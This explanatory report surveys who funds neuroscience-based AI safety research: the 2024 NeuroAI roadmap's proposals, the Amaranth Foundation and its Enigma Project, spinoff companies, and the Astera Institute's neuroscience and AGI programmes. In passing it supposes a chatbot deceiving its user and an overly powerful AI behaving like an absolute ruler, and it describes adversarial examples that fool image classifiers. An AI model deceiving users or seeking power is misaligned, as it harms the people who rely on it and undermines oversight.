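# Who funds neuroscience-based AI safety research

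## What neuroscience-based AI safety research is and what it needs money for

AI safety researchers try to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a system pursues something its makers did not intend. Most of them study AI systems directly, but a smaller group uses findings, data or methods from neuroscience to make AI systems safer. This work is called NeuroAI safety research. It is part of NeuroAI, a wider area of research that uses brain science to improve AI or uses AI to help explain the brain.

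### Why look to the brain

AI researchers have already used ideas from neuroscience to make AI more capable. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) traces convolutional networks, a family of image-recognition systems, to Hubel and Wiesel's description of repeating feature detectors in the visual cortex, and likens the attention mechanism in today's language models to the brain's "covert attention". The case for using neuroscience to make AI safer starts from the observation that humans are the only known example of general intelligence and have habits that engineers would like to copy. People cope with unfamiliar situations, usually explore without causing damage, work out what a vague request means, and cooperate. AI models do some of this badly. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) calls current models "fragile" on many cognitive tasks, because small disturbances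 that people handle easily can change the result.

One objection is that humans also wage war, deceive each other and favour their own kin. Supporters answer that engineers should copy selectively, for example by taking the robustness of human vision and leaving out aggression and the pursuit of power. That is reasonable, but it assumes that someone can find the parts of the brain responsible for the good traits and separate them from the rest, which nobody has yet done for a trait like cooperation.

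Another worry is that lessons from the brain may make AI more capable without making it safer. A later version of *NeuroAI and Beyond*, based on a workshop that the US National Science Foundation convened in August 2025, lists three gaps that neuroscience should help to close: AI's inability to interact with the physical world, learning that produces brittle systems, and wasteful use of energy and data. Brittleness is a problem for both safety and performance, while the other two gaps are mostly about performance.

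### The 2024 roadmap and its three aims

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (the "2024 roadmap" below) is the most detailed attempt to work out what neuroscience could do for AI safety. Patrick Mineault and colleagues wrote the 152-page survey, and the Amaranth Foundation, a private funder, published it in November 2024. Its three safety aims come from a 2018 framework by researchers at the AI company DeepMind.

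*Robustness* means that a system keeps working properly when its inputs are unusual or when someone tampers with them. In the roadmap's example, an image-recognition model confidently labels a chihuahua as a microwave after a change to the photograph that is too slight for a person to notice. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples.

*Specification* means that the goal a system pursues matches what people want from it. The standard example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It does exactly what its makers asked and turns everything, including them, into paperclips.

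*Assurance* means that people can check what a system is doing and correct it. If a chatbot gives a false answer, a researcher who could read the chatbot's internal activity might be able to tell whether it lacked the fact, was repeating a common error, or was deceiving the user. Each of these problems needs a different fix.

### Eight proposals

Mineault and colleagues evaluated eight ways in which neuroscience might serve these aims. They differ greatly in what they need.

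| Proposal | Idea | Data or tools needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineer sensory systems | Find out why animal vision and hearing are hard to fool, and build the same into AI | Large recordings from sensory areas, including responses to adversarial examples; shareable digital twins |
| Build embodied digital twins | Imitate a whole animal or person, brain and body, in a simulated world | Wireless recording and camera tracking of freely moving animals; simulated bodies |
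| Build biophysically detailed models | Simulate a brain from its wiring upwards | Connectomes; measurements of how each type of cell behaves; simulation software |
| Develop better cognitive architectures | Write down how people reason, in modules that engineers can inspect | Large experiments on human behaviour; a new programming language |
| Fine-tune AI on brain data | Train AI on the process behind a human decision as well as the result | Ten hours or more of recording per person; better neural interfaces |
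| Build an evolutionary curriculum | Train AI on tasks in roughly the order in which evolution posed them | An open simulation platform; methods for passing skills compactly between generations of AI |
| Infer the brain's loss functions | Work out what brains strive for, and give AI the desirable parts | Maps and recordings of reward circuits; datasets that can tell rival theories apart |
| Use neuroscience methods for interpretability | Study AI models' internals with techniques made for brains | Adapted analysis methods; benchmarks; models that are easier to read |

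A *digital twin* is a computer model trained to predict how a particular brain or brain area responds. To build a twin of a mouse's visual cortex, researchers show the animal thousands of images, record thousands of neurons, and train an artificial network to predict each neuron's response. The network has a shared core, which turns an image into a set of features, and a separate readout for each neuron, which weights those features.

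Pooling ten earlier studies, Mineault and colleagues found that a twin's accuracy rises with recording time *t* roughly as σ(*a* log *t* + *c*), where σ is an S-shaped curve and *a* and *c* are constants fitted to the data. In the middle of that curve, each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the recording time by about the same factor, so the cost of data rises quickly. They projected that a twin would capture 80% of the predictable part of a neuron's response after about 3 hours of recording in the macaque's primary visual cortex, 8 hours in the mouse's, and 26 hours in a higher macaque visual area. These are best-case figures, since the test images resembled the training images. Sharing data reduces the recording needed. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues that the roadmap cites, a core trained on eight mice needed 16 minutes of recording from a new mouse to match what 76 minutes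 from that mouse alone would give. This is probably the best argument for paying for one large public dataset rather than many small private ones.

It is much less clear whether a good twin would make AI safer. Several groups have trained image classifiers partly to match animal recordings, and the classifiers became harder to fool. In one case, data from about 8,000 mouse neurons raised accuracy on noisy images by 22.5%. But most of these studies compared their classifiers with ordinary, undefended networks. Mineault and colleagues ran a fairer test in simulation, using a robust artificial network in place of the brain. On their smallest dataset, a student network that learned only from labels got 45% right under attack. A student that also matched the robust network's internal activity got 62%. Adversarial training, which trains a network on doctored examples and needs no brain data, got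 68%. Combining the two methods added at most one percentage point. In a second simulation, with photographs, the benefit of matching shrank and then disappeared as noise in the measured activity increased. Real brain recordings are very noisy. Mineault and colleagues conclude that the direct path from neural data to robust AI is narrow, and they put more hope in understanding *why* brains are robust.

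The biophysical proposal depends on the *connectome*, a map of all the neurons in a brain, or part of one, and the connections between them. Scientists finished the first, of a worm with about 300 neurons, in 1986 after a decade of work. Since then they have mapped the whole brain of an adult fruit fly. Mapping a human brain by the same method, electron microscopy, would cost an estimated $20 trillion to $59 trillion, which is why funders pay so much attention to new mapping methods. Even a perfect map would generally not show the strength of each connection, the rules by which connections change as an animal learns, or the effects of chemicals such as dopamine that alter how whole circuits behave. Modellers would have to measure these separately or infer them.

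The bottleneck for fine-tuning on brain data is the *neural interface*, a device or method that records from the brain, stimulates it, or both. Companies can already buy human judgements cheaply by asking people to click on answers, so brain data must provide either more information for the money or information that clicks can't, such as a person's motives or unspoken distrust. By one estimate, a wide range of overt human behaviour conveys at most about 10 bits a second. Electrodes inside the human cortex have reached roughly 6.5 to 13 bits a second, and functional MRI, which tracks blood flow from outside the skull, up to about 7. The best interfaces can therefore compete with behaviour on quantity, but they require surgery. Fine-tuning speech models on brain scans of people listening to stories improved their performance on several language tasks, but an attempt to fine-tune language models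 on scans of people making moral decisions found no effect, perhaps because there was too little data.

The proposal to infer the brain's loss functions bears most directly on what goals an AI should have. A learning system learns to minimize a loss function or maximize a reward function. In animals, reward signals come from brain circuits, many of them below the cortex, and guide what the animal seeks, avoids and learns. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has proposed finding the circuits behind human social and moral instincts, editing that list, and building the result into future AI. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, his revised series, rests on the claim that brain-like AI will have an explicit reward function and that designing it well is a critical, unsolved problem.

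In practice, current data rarely single out one answer. Researchers have found that a network trained to predict the next word and a network trained to translate German into English predicted people's brain responses to podcasts equally well. Because the two networks had such different goals, their equal fit is weak evidence of which goal the brain has. Better-designed experiments might distinguish between the goals, but recordings made for other purposes probably won't.

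The remaining proposals need less biology. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who wrote the roadmap's part on the evolutionary curriculum, compares the hoped-for result to the domestication of dogs, which read human cues well because they share much of our social wiring. Zador calculates that finding one correct path through 20 yes-or-no choices takes up to 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, attempts, but at most 5 × 16 = 80 with four known waypoints. This only helps if someone knows the right waypoints, and nobody knows them for human-like values. Cognitive architectures mainly require behavioural experiments and a lot of software engineering. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, may be the cheapest of all, since AI researchers can already read every connection in a model they own. For the same reason, it may have the least left to gain from neuroscience, since many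 neuroscience methods exist to cope with noisy and partial recordings.

### Which work suits which kind of organization

Mineault and colleagues divided the work by the sort of organization that could do it. For projects that produce tools or data, they recommended coordinated efforts in a national laboratory, a focused research organization (FRO), a research nonprofit or an ambitious startup. They named five as good targets for the following seven years, which means by about the end of 2031:

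- high-bandwidth neural interfaces for animals and humans, including longer-lasting electrodes and ultrasound imaging of brain activity;
- large-scale recordings of animals and humans behaving naturally;
- detailed virtual animals, with bodies and surroundings, that an observer could not tell from real ones;
- reconstruction of the circuits behind robust behaviour, up to a simplified simulation of the whole mouse cortex;
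- general-purpose AI models trained on many kinds of brain data from many species.

They think ordinary academic grants suit three other jobs: using neural data to make AI more robust, developing better interpretability tools, and creating benchmarks that measure whether an AI model represents the world as people do.

The division follows from how universities work. A doctoral student can test a new interpretability method within a few years and publish the result. Building an electrode or a brain-wide dataset takes engineers, expensive machines and years of routine work that produces few papers. *Building AI Neuroscience* (Mineault, 2026) describes a field of small university laboratories where it is not uncommon for postdocs and graduate students to carry a single project for a decade. Fellous and colleagues similarly consider much of the research on AI with bodies too big for any one laboratory,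 and suggest learning from particle physics and space telescopes. But physicists who build a collider largely agree on what it should measure, while the eight proposals differ on whether wiring, activity or behaviour matters most.

### Who pays

Three kinds of organization recur in the funding of this work. A private foundation gives away a donor's money and can back a speculative idea quickly if the donor likes it. A government research agency spends taxpayers' money, normally through open competitions and for a public purpose such as health, and usually on a far larger scale. A focused research organization (FRO) is a nonprofit with a full-time team, a fixed budget and a fixed term, set up to build one tool or dataset for public use. It raises money from foundations or governments and spends it on its own staff, so a total of the field's funding must not count the same money both as a grant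 to the FRO and as part of the FRO's budget.

### Two distinctions about money

How funding relates to AI safety matters as much as the amount. Safety is sometimes the stated aim. For example, the Foresight Institute, a US nonprofit, says applicants for its *Neurotechnology for Safe AI Grant* should show a clear path towards safer AI, even if they are building a dataset that links connectomics (the making and study of connectomes) with safety research.

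Other funding pays for tools that safety proposals need. A team that receives it has to deliver a map, an electrode or a recording, and can fully succeed without doing any safety research. A connectome belongs in this category even if its backers are motivated by safety, because other people would still have to use the map to make an AI system safer.

Elsewhere, any benefit to AI safety is a by-product. The US government's medical research agency, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), runs the BRAIN Initiative, which develops tools for studying the brain. Nearly 2,000 people attended its NeuroAI workshop. The announcement, NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Bridging Brains and AI*, anticipates "virtual neuroscience", in which computer models do some of the work of experiments. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *BRAIN NeuroAI Post-Workshop Summary* (2024) describes a discussion of medical devices that match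 the brain's natural rhythms, where "safety" concerns bringing such devices into medical use. Nobody promised that the resulting science would help people working on AI safety, though it might.

The other distinction is between money spent, committed and proposed. Spent money has already been paid out. Committed money is promised over a period, and funders can delay it, cut it or attach conditions. Proposed money is an estimate of what a project would cost, and may never be provided. For example, Marblestone and Payne forecast in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* that a connectome once projected to cost a billion dollars could soon cost nearer to $30 million, but no one has paid that sum.

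Adding these together gives a meaningless total. For example, a sum might include an imaginary $1 million grant, already paid, to test whether brain data make image models harder to fool; Marblestone and Payne's $30 million; and an imaginary $100 million that a government has promised over ten years for implants to treat paralysis. The total would be $131 million, of which AI safety research would have received $1 million.

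## The Amaranth Foundation

The Amaranth Foundation is a private US funder of research on ageing and the brain. It published the 2024 roadmap and supports several of the projects the roadmap recommends. It also employs Patrick Mineault, who led the writing of the roadmap. Its money comes from one man, James Fickel, who has spent far more on startups than on NeuroAI.

### James Fickel's money

In 2016, when Fickel was 25, he put all $400,000 he had from software development and stock trading into Ethereum, a little-known cryptocurrency that then cost about 80 cents a unit. The price had passed $3,000 by November 2024, according to the journalist Ashlee Vance's *Eight years ago, this crypto billionaire went all in on Ethereum* (2024), the first profile in which Fickel discussed his giving. If he had kept all of his roughly 500,000 units, they would have been worth about $1.5 billion at that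 price. A fortune made from one cryptocurrency can shrink quickly, which is a risk for any project that needs his support for a decade.

Fickel tired of the cryptocurrency business during the pandemic, moved to Texas in 2020 and began reading about the biology of ageing. In 2021 he founded Amaranth and hired Alex Colville, then a doctoral student in genetics at Stanford, to help him choose projects. He started with longevity. His interest in Alzheimer's disease and mental health then led him to brain science more broadly, and he turned to AI after that.

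From the start he made both grants and venture investments. According to Vance, Amaranth put $100 million into about 30 companies and research groups in its first 18 months. Startups, including one making drugs to extend dogs' lives, received 70% of the money, and ambitious academic projects received the rest.

The two activities now have separate names. The foundation's home page, *Funding ambitious research in longevity and neuroscience*, describes Starbloom Capital as a sister organization that invests in longevity biotech, NeuroAI and "emerging industries". The two organizations share a chief operating officer. Starbloom's recent deals have mostly been in health and cryptocurrency. StartupIntros' *Starbloom Capital* lists it among the investors in a $105 million round in March 2026 for Cognito Therapeutics, which is developing a treatment for Alzheimer's. That sum came from all the investors,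 so it is little guide to Starbloom's own share.

There is a sensible case for combining grants with investments. A good electrode or drug eventually needs a manufacturer, and a donor who can also invest can keep funding a project after it outgrows a university. But investors need something to sell, and much of what would help AI safety has no obvious buyer. No company makes money when a scientist finds that a promising AI design is dangerous, so research of that kind depends almost entirely on the grants.

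### How much of it goes to NeuroAI

Several totals are in circulation, and they cover different things.

| Date | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| First 18 months, from 2021 | $100 million | About $70 million for startups and $30 million for academic projects |
| November 2024 | Over $200 million | Startups and university laboratories together |
| Home page, undated | Over $50 million | Research funding "donated and committed" |
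| Later figures from the foundation | Nearly $100 million, and over $250 million | Grants and investments respectively |

The totals overlap, so they can't be added together. In the latest figures, grants make up a little over a quarter of the total. The $50 million figure on the home page combines paid and promised money, and covers brain ageing and the genetics of centenarians as well as NeuroAI and neurotechnology.

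The clearest figure for the foundation's NeuroAI funding is $30 million for the Enigma Project at Stanford University, which Vance described in 2024 as its most recent contribution. That is about 30% of the later grant total, but about 9% of grants and investments combined. NeuroAI is therefore a large part of Fickel's philanthropy but probably a small part of his total funding. He has also backed E11 Bio, which develops brain-mapping methods, and Forest Neurotech, which works on ultrasound devices for the brain.

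US private foundations must report their grants in annual tax filings, but searching for this one by name is misleading. Grantable's *Amaranth Foundation*, an entry in a database of grant-makers, describes a Philadelphia charity unrelated to Fickel, with about $45,000 in assets, which made 47 grants averaging $6,000 in 2024. The American Federation for Aging Research (AFAR), whose board Fickel joined, says he has also given through a "Fickel Family Foundation", so some grants credited to Amaranth may appear under another name. Until someone matches the grants to filings, the totals rest on what Fickel and his staff have said.

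### The theory of impact

According to Vance, Fickel thinks nobody really knows which new AI abilities are safe. He therefore wants AI to have values and ways of representing the world similar to ours, and to stay close to human abilities until people know how to design something more powerful. He thinks a digital model of the brain would help by showing how people think and where their values come from. AI developers could then train their systems on these findings.

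Mineault and colleagues make this argument more carefully in the roadmap. They attribute human cooperation partly to constraints that evolution built into the brain so that people could learn from a society and live in one. If scientists could identify those constraints and how the brain implements them, engineers might be able to give AI something similar. The researchers see another benefit in making AI humanlike, because people have long experience of dealing with that kind of mind.

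Prosocial behaviour, or behaviour that helps other people, is the first thing the foundation hopes to learn from. An essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, lists the abilities behind it: working out what someone else believes, understanding what they mean by a vague remark, and knowing the social rules. An AI system with these abilities would be less likely to carry out an instruction in a way that its user would hate. But someone can understand people without caring about them, as a skilled fraudster does. To make AI cooperative, researchers would also have to find what makes people want to cooperate, which probably means studying reward circuits.

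The foundation also hopes that AI systems built more like the brain would be easier to inspect. The brain is modular, in that different regions do different jobs, and sparse, in that each neuron connects to a tiny fraction of the others and few are very active at once. In an AI system with the same properties, an inspector might be able to find and examine the part responsible for a worrying behaviour without having to understand everything else. This is plausible, but neuroscientists still can't interpret the brain, even though it has these properties. Part of the trouble is that they see so little of the brain at once, which wouldn't be a problem with an AI model. Even so, a modular network may be easier to inspect than other networks but still difficult.

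A bigger difficulty is that human cooperation may depend on circumstances as well as brains. People are roughly equal in strength, need each other, and can be punished by others. A very powerful AI with the same instincts would be in a different position, perhaps closer to that of an absolute ruler, and absolute rulers have often behaved badly. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They argue for copying selectively partly because exceptional intelligence doesn't guarantee ethical behaviour and even identical twins can lead very different lives.

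The properties of the brain that a funder can hope to copy depend on what it pays scientists to measure. The roadmap borrows a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, who divided the study of the brain into three levels: the problem the brain is solving, the method it uses, and the physical machinery that carries out the method. Working out what the brain strives for belongs to the first level, digital twins of the senses to the second, and detailed simulations based on connectomes to the third. Mineault and colleagues want work on all three. Among the neuroscience projects that Amaranth's home page singles out, Enigma is mainly about the method and E11 Bio about the machinery, while Forest Neurotech makes a tool. Fickel's question about values belongs to the first level, but none of these projects is mainly about what the brain strives for.

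### The Enigma Project

Andreas Tolias, a Stanford professor and co-author of the roadmap, is a founding director of Enigma. The project is building a *foundation model* of the brain, meaning a large AI model that researchers train on a broad collection of data and can use for many purposes. Enigma's model learns from simultaneous recordings of what an animal sees, what its neurons do, and how it behaves.

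Tolias's group had earlier built a digital twin of the mouse visual cortex from recordings of neural activity in mice watching action films, as Weiler describes in *Building AI simulations of the human brain*. A scientist can try thousands of new images on such a model in an afternoon, pick the few that give the strangest results, and test only those in a living animal.

Enigma extends the approach to much more data. Stanford's *The Enigma Project* describes transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, with about one billion parameters (the numbers a network learns). The team went from 8 to 64 graphics processors on Marlowe, the university's shared computing cluster. Stanford's *Marlowe Computing Spotlight* describes a larger effort, with models of several billion parameters on 128 processors. This effort uses recordings from more than 300 mice and over 200 billion data points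 from MICrONS, a large dataset on the mouse visual cortex. The team plans to cover primates as well as mice.

Amaranth's $30 million doesn't cover the whole cost of this work, since Stanford supports the cluster and engineers from the chip company NVIDIA helped tune the software.

The link to AI safety is looser than Fickel's account implies. In the Marlowe article, the team says its model is meant to serve as a tool for neuroscience and to inspire designs for more efficient computer vision. Neither purpose is about safety. The nearest thing to a safety aim is Tolias's wish to design AI that is "smarter, more efficient, and inherently interpretable", as reported in a profile by the Simons Foundation, another funder of science. Of these qualities, only interpretability is clearly good for safety.

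Enigma's data come largely from animals looking at things, which also limits what anyone can learn from the model. The data might help explain why vision is hard to fool, which would be useful for robustness, but they are unlikely to explain why people keep promises. Keeping promises has little to do with a mouse's visual cortex and depends more on circuits deeper in the brain.

Even for vision, predicting how the brain responds may not lead to understanding how it works. *The Transmitter's Future of AI brain models sparks debate (2026)* reports that neuroscientists are divided over whether foundation models that predict brain responses will help explain how brains work. The disagreement matters a great deal for Amaranth. A model with billions of parameters that perfectly predicts the activity of a mouse's neurons could be nearly as hard to understand as the mouse's brain. It would still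 be much easier to experiment on, because researchers can record every unit, repeat any test exactly and switch off any part. It is an open question whether that is enough to understand the brain, and interpretability researchers face a similar question with language models.

The work has already had a small side effect on ordinary AI. The team's methods for training across many processors set a speed record on the nanoGPT benchmark, which involves training a small language model as fast as possible. One record on a small model poses little danger, but it shows how easily a brain project can help AI capabilities. The benefit came before any safety result and didn't require understanding the brain.

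### When grants lead to companies

Metamorphic, a company in Palo Alto, says its founding team previously worked on Enigma, MICrONS and Neuropixels, a family of electrodes that record from many neurons at once. The company is training foundation models on neural data, and argues that the next advances in AI will come from a change of form, "from artificial to natural intelligence".

In the job advertisement *ML Research Engineer (Language)*, Metamorphic seeks someone to build state-of-the-art large language models and offers equity in the company. Its *General Application* lists openings in robotics, computer vision and reinforcement learning. The skills required for the language job include alignment, which means training a model to behave as its developers want. Otherwise, the company presents itself as a developer of better AI, and robustness is one of several qualities it hopes to take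 from the brain. Its models might turn out safer than others, but its pitch to recruits doesn't depend on that.

Something similar happened at Forest Neurotech, which was a nonprofit when Amaranth backed it. Forest developed Forest-1, a device that uses ultrasound to image the brain. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface company, began as an internal project at Forest. Two of Merge's founders, Sumner Norman and Tyson Aflalo, came from Forest. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is also a founder, in a personal capacity. OpenAI joined Merge's first funding round in January 2026 and promised in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) to collaborate on AI models for the research.

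Merge wants to connect with neurons using molecules and ultrasound instead of implants in brain tissue. If it succeeds, researchers could collect far more data from healthy people than surgery allows. Merge also fits Fickel's hope for a safer integration of humans and machines. OpenAI's reasons are more commercial, since it expects brain-computer interfaces to give people a natural way to interact with AI. An interface that makes AI more useful will sell even if it doesn't make AI safer.

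A company can look like a success to a donor because it can raise more money than any foundation would give, and pay engineers enough to keep them from leaving for an AI laboratory. But companies are usually less open with their research, because a dataset that a donor would pay a nonprofit to publish may be the most valuable thing a company's investors own.

Secrecy would be especially harmful here, because a laboratory can use another group's digital twin to cut its own recording time only if that group releases it. Secrecy also makes safety claims hard to test. If a company says that brain data made its model more robust, outsiders need the data, or at least the model, to find out whether ordinary training would have done as well. One argument for secrecy is that if brain-derived designs prove powerful, publishing them would help careless developers as much as careful ones. That may be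 a reason to withhold some designs, but it is a weak reason to withhold brain recordings from mice watching films.

What a team has already released stays available after it founds a company, and Metamorphic or Merge may publish a good deal. The public is more likely to lose the next dataset and model, along with the attention of the people who know how to make them. A funder can protect itself by making release by a set date a condition of the grant, which is easier to negotiate before a project has investors.

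### Who wrote the roadmap

Mineault and colleagues wrote for neuroscientists who might want to contribute to AI safety and for AI safety funders who might want to pay for neuroscience. Many of the ideas existed only in blog posts, white papers and short talks. For each, they described the proposal in more detail, asked which safety problem it would address, worked out what data and equipment it would need, and made recommendations. They preferred proposals that would improve safety without greatly increasing capabilities.

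Six of the 15 authors had ties to Amaranth, so the group was not disinterested. Mineault, Niccolò Zanichelli and Joanne Peng gave the foundation as their affiliation. Tolias helps to direct Enigma and Andrew Payne was at E11 Bio, both of which Amaranth funds. Adam Marblestone runs Convergent Research, which launched E11 Bio, and Amaranth lists him on its advisory board. Peng had also led Amaranth's investments in Enigma, E11 Bio and Forest Neurotech, so she was assessing a field that she had already backed heavily.

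When the roadmap came out, organizations the foundation backs were already working on three of its five big targets: better neural interfaces, including ultrasound imaging (Forest); the reconstruction of brain circuits (E11 Bio); and general-purpose models trained on brain data (Enigma).

This doesn't make the recommendations wrong. In a field this small, most of the people who know what a connectome costs are trying to build one, and a funder that believes in an idea will usually have paid for some of the work on it. The document also reports simulations in which adversarial training beat imitation of a brain-like network, which weakens the case for neural recordings as a quick route to robust AI. Including those results suggests that the group wasn't only trying to raise money.

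The conflict of interest matters more for the decisions about scale. Readers can check a simulation more easily than a judgement that one kind of tool deserves a large, coordinated project while another needs only ordinary academic grants. A second funder considering the same list should consult neuroscientists who don't stand to gain and AI safety researchers who would use the results. No author listed an affiliation with an AI company or AI safety organization.

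### Is neuroscience too slow?

The most common objection is that neuroscience moves too slowly to influence AI while it still matters. The roadmap's supporters accept that this criticism is fair given the field's record. According to the roadmap, the computing power that goes into AI has doubled every 6 to 10 months, while the number of neurons that scientists can record at once has doubled about every 5.2 years with electrodes and about every 1.6 years with imaging, which detects active neurons under a microscope.

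We can compare them over 5.2 years, which is one doubling period for electrodes. The growth factor is 2 raised to the number of doublings in that time.

| Quantity | Doubling time | Doublings in 5.2 years | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons recorded with electrodes | 5.2 years | 1 | 2 times |
| Neurons recorded with imaging | 1.6 years | 3.25 | About 9.5 times |
| AI computing power, slower estimate | 10 months | 6.24 | About 76 times |
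| AI computing power, faster estimate | 6 months | 10.4 | About 1,350 times |

AI's computing power grows between 38 and 675 times as much as electrode recording over the period, and roughly 8 to 142 times as much as imaging. Enigma, for example, moved from 8 processors to 128, which is four doublings. Electrode recording would take more than 20 years to double four times at its historical rate.

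These ratios are less damning than they look, because a neuron and a unit of computing power are different things. Neuroscience can also be useful to AI without growing as fast, as long as its findings come in time. If someone found out why human vision resists adversarial examples, engineers could apply the finding to a large model as well as a small one, provided it still worked at that size.

The foundation's documents are hard to reconcile on timing. The roadmap's big targets run to about the end of 2031. In August 2025, Amaranth issued a request for information, which funders use to gather ideas before deciding what to fund. Amaranth's working assumption was that AI would automate AI research by late 2027. If so, the tools and datasets would be finished about four years after AI systems had started to design their successors, and the important choices about those systems might already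 have been made.

A funder that believes the 2027 date can reasonably either favour work that produces results quickly, such as applying existing neuroscience methods to existing AI models, or count on AI to speed up neuroscience. Since the request, the foundation has argued in detail for the second option. It isn't clear what grants, if any, the request led to.

Mineault made that argument in a post in June 2026. Running experiments on brains is slow and expensive, so he proposes to move as much of the work as possible into software, where AI agents can do it. Funders would first pay for atlases, which he defines as datasets complete enough to answer many questions their makers never thought of. His examples include FlyWire, a connectome of the fruit fly, and the Natural Scenes Dataset, a set of human brain scans. Digital twins would come next, so agents could run simulated experiments.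 Scientists would then test the most promising ideas on real animals and people, and use the results to correct the twins.

Parts of this already work. Mineault cites a 2026 study by Aygün and colleagues in which an AI research agent matched or beat the best existing methods for predicting neural activity. Agents are well suited to such problems because they can try an idea, get a score and try again thousands of times.

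Collecting the atlas is harder to accelerate because someone still has to operate on the mouse, keep it healthy and run the microscope. An agent that explores a digital twin can discover only what the twin has captured, and twins are least reliable in unfamiliar conditions, which matter most for robustness. The same AI agents can also speed up AI research, which already happens mostly in software, so neuroscience could move several times faster than it does today and still fall further behind AI research.

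The post also shifts some of its focus away from AI safety. It opens by giving neurodegenerative disease and understanding intelligence as the reasons for urgency, and those goals would justify the spending even if it did nothing for AI safety. This is a natural hedge for a foundation that began with ageing, but it makes it harder to tell how much of Amaranth's spending on any future atlas would be for safety.

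Still, the plan gives a good reason to collect data early. If capable AI agents are coming soon, the most useful thing a neuroscience funder can have ready for them is a large, well-labelled dataset that would take years to gather from scratch. Mineault wants atlases on open platforms, with sample code, so that any laboratory's agents can use them. If a company owns the next large recordings, only its agents will be able to learn from them.

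## The Astera Institute and private money for brain-like AI

The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb and his spouse, the biologist Seemay Chou, founded the Astera Institute, a US nonprofit, in 2020. It has promised more than four times as much money to brain science and brain-inspired AI as the Amaranth Foundation has put into all its grants and investments. Astera also has the more ambitious goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform tasks as well as people can, and it employs its own scientists to work on this.

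### Two ten-year commitments

In December 2025, Astera launched a neuroscience programme under Doris Tsao, with more than $600 million for the next decade. Two months later, McCaleb promised more than $1 billion over a decade for AGI research under Dileep George (*Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, 2026). The two sums are separate, according to the Forbes article *This Crypto Billionaire Wants To Use The Human Brain As A Blueprint* (2026), republished by QOSHE. Together they total at least $1.6 billion, or about $160 million a year if Astera spends the money evenly.

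All of this money is committed, and it depends on the fortune of one man, McCaleb, which Forbes put at about $3.9 billion in March 2026. The two promises amount to roughly 41% of that. McCaleb made his fortune by founding the cryptocurrency projects Ripple and Stellar, so Astera is exposed to the same kind of market as Amaranth.

McCaleb is also chief executive of both programmes. In February, McCaleb and Chou (2026) announced a reorganization in *Sharpening Astera's focus*. It separated the foundation, which Chou runs, from technical divisions that work more like startups. The divisions can hire staff, sign contracts, hold competitions and invest in companies as well as give grants. This should allow quick decisions. But when the donor is also the chief executive, there may be nobody with the power to stop a line of research that he still likes after it has become dangerous.

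### Reading and writing the brain

Tsao is known for working out how the primate brain recognizes faces. She found that neurons represent an object's identity with a geometric code, in which a pattern of activity corresponds roughly to a position in an abstract space of objects. At Astera she is pursuing the broader idea that the brain builds its picture of the world by combining basic units according to rules, much as a speaker uses grammar to combine words. Astera acknowledges that this is still a hypothesis.

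Her team plans to test the hypothesis in two stages. First, the researchers will record from large numbers of neurons while animals see and do many different things, and look for the units and the rules. Then they will try to write patterns back into the brain. One method they plan to use is holographic optogenetics, in which researchers genetically alter neurons to respond to light, then aim light at chosen cells. If the team can compose a pattern it has never recorded, and the animal behaves as if it sees the object the pattern should represent, the hypothesis will have passed a harder test than predicting neural activity, which is what Enigma's models do.

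According to Forbes, the work starts with mice, which will wear small brain-computer interfaces while they do simple tasks such as finding their way through a maze, and is meant to move on to monkeys and people. By late 2026 the programme, now called Astera Neuro, listed 13 team members, including McCaleb and support staff. Wim Vanduffel, previously a professor at KU Leuven in Belgium, leads work on an open atlas of the macaque brain, and a probe engineer is developing flexible electrodes. Astera was advertising eight more jobs and a fellowship for recent graduates that starts in June 2027. The programme's news consisted of an essay and three announcements about leaders and organization, with no experimental results yet. That is normal for a laboratory in its first year, since developing electrodes and training monkeys takes time.

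The programme's stated purpose has shifted. In December 2025, Astera put new ways of "building and steering AI systems" first among three expected benefits. Astera's *Understanding and engineering consciousness* describes the ultimate mission as taking consciousness "from evolved to engineered". The main practical reasons are to treat brain disorders and to find out whether an AI system could be conscious. Astera's *Neuro* still links the work to AI. The principles that Tsao's team finds could guide the design of AI models, and running those models would test the principles. AI safety is no longer among the reasons. Whether an AI has experiences matters a good deal for how people should treat it, but knowing this wouldn't show whether it is safe.

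### The AGI programme

The AGI programme grew out of Obelisk, a smaller team that Astera had supported for years. George came from Google DeepMind. He had earlier co-founded Numenta, which develops theories of the neocortex, and Vicarious, whose software learned from few examples to read the distorted text websites use to block bots. Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla, also from DeepMind, leads research on world models, which an AI system uses to predict what will happen next. George told Forbes he hoped to have 30 researchers by the end of 2026.

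Astera's *Neuro-AI* lists some of the questions they are working on:

- how an agent can keep learning as its surroundings change;
- how it can work out which of its actions earned a reward that comes rarely;
- how planning and reasoning about hypothetical situations arise;
- what the structure of the neocortex can teach engineers about learning from little data.

The team measures progress on tasks at which people still do much better than the best AI. Its research questions are all about capabilities. Good answers would help build an agent that is better at achieving its goals, but none of the questions addresses what those goals should be.

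Astera used to write more about safety. In May 2025, Astera's *AGI Program* included a safety section in which Astera promised to assess risks continually and to consider the safety implications before releasing code or publishing results. An early 2026 version of Astera's *Neuro-AI* still referred to "safe and successful AGI". By mid-2026, Astera had rewritten the description around efficiency and removed the safety section. The new description doesn't prove that Astera's practice has changed, but the promise to consider safety before publishing was a definite safeguard, and Astera's current publishing rules work against it.

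The current version of Astera's open-science policy dates from 10 December 2025 (Astera, 2025). Astera forbids its researchers to spend its time or money on journal articles. They must instead publish code, data and written results as soon as others can use them, under licences that let anyone, including companies, copy and adapt them. Astera's *Impact through openness* extends these rules to grantees and contractors, and to failed attempts. Researchers can ask for an exception when data raise privacy or security concerns, and Astera decides case by case. The policy has no separate procedure for a result that is safe to read but dangerous to build, such as a much better learning algorithm.

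### How brain-like AI is supposed to be safer

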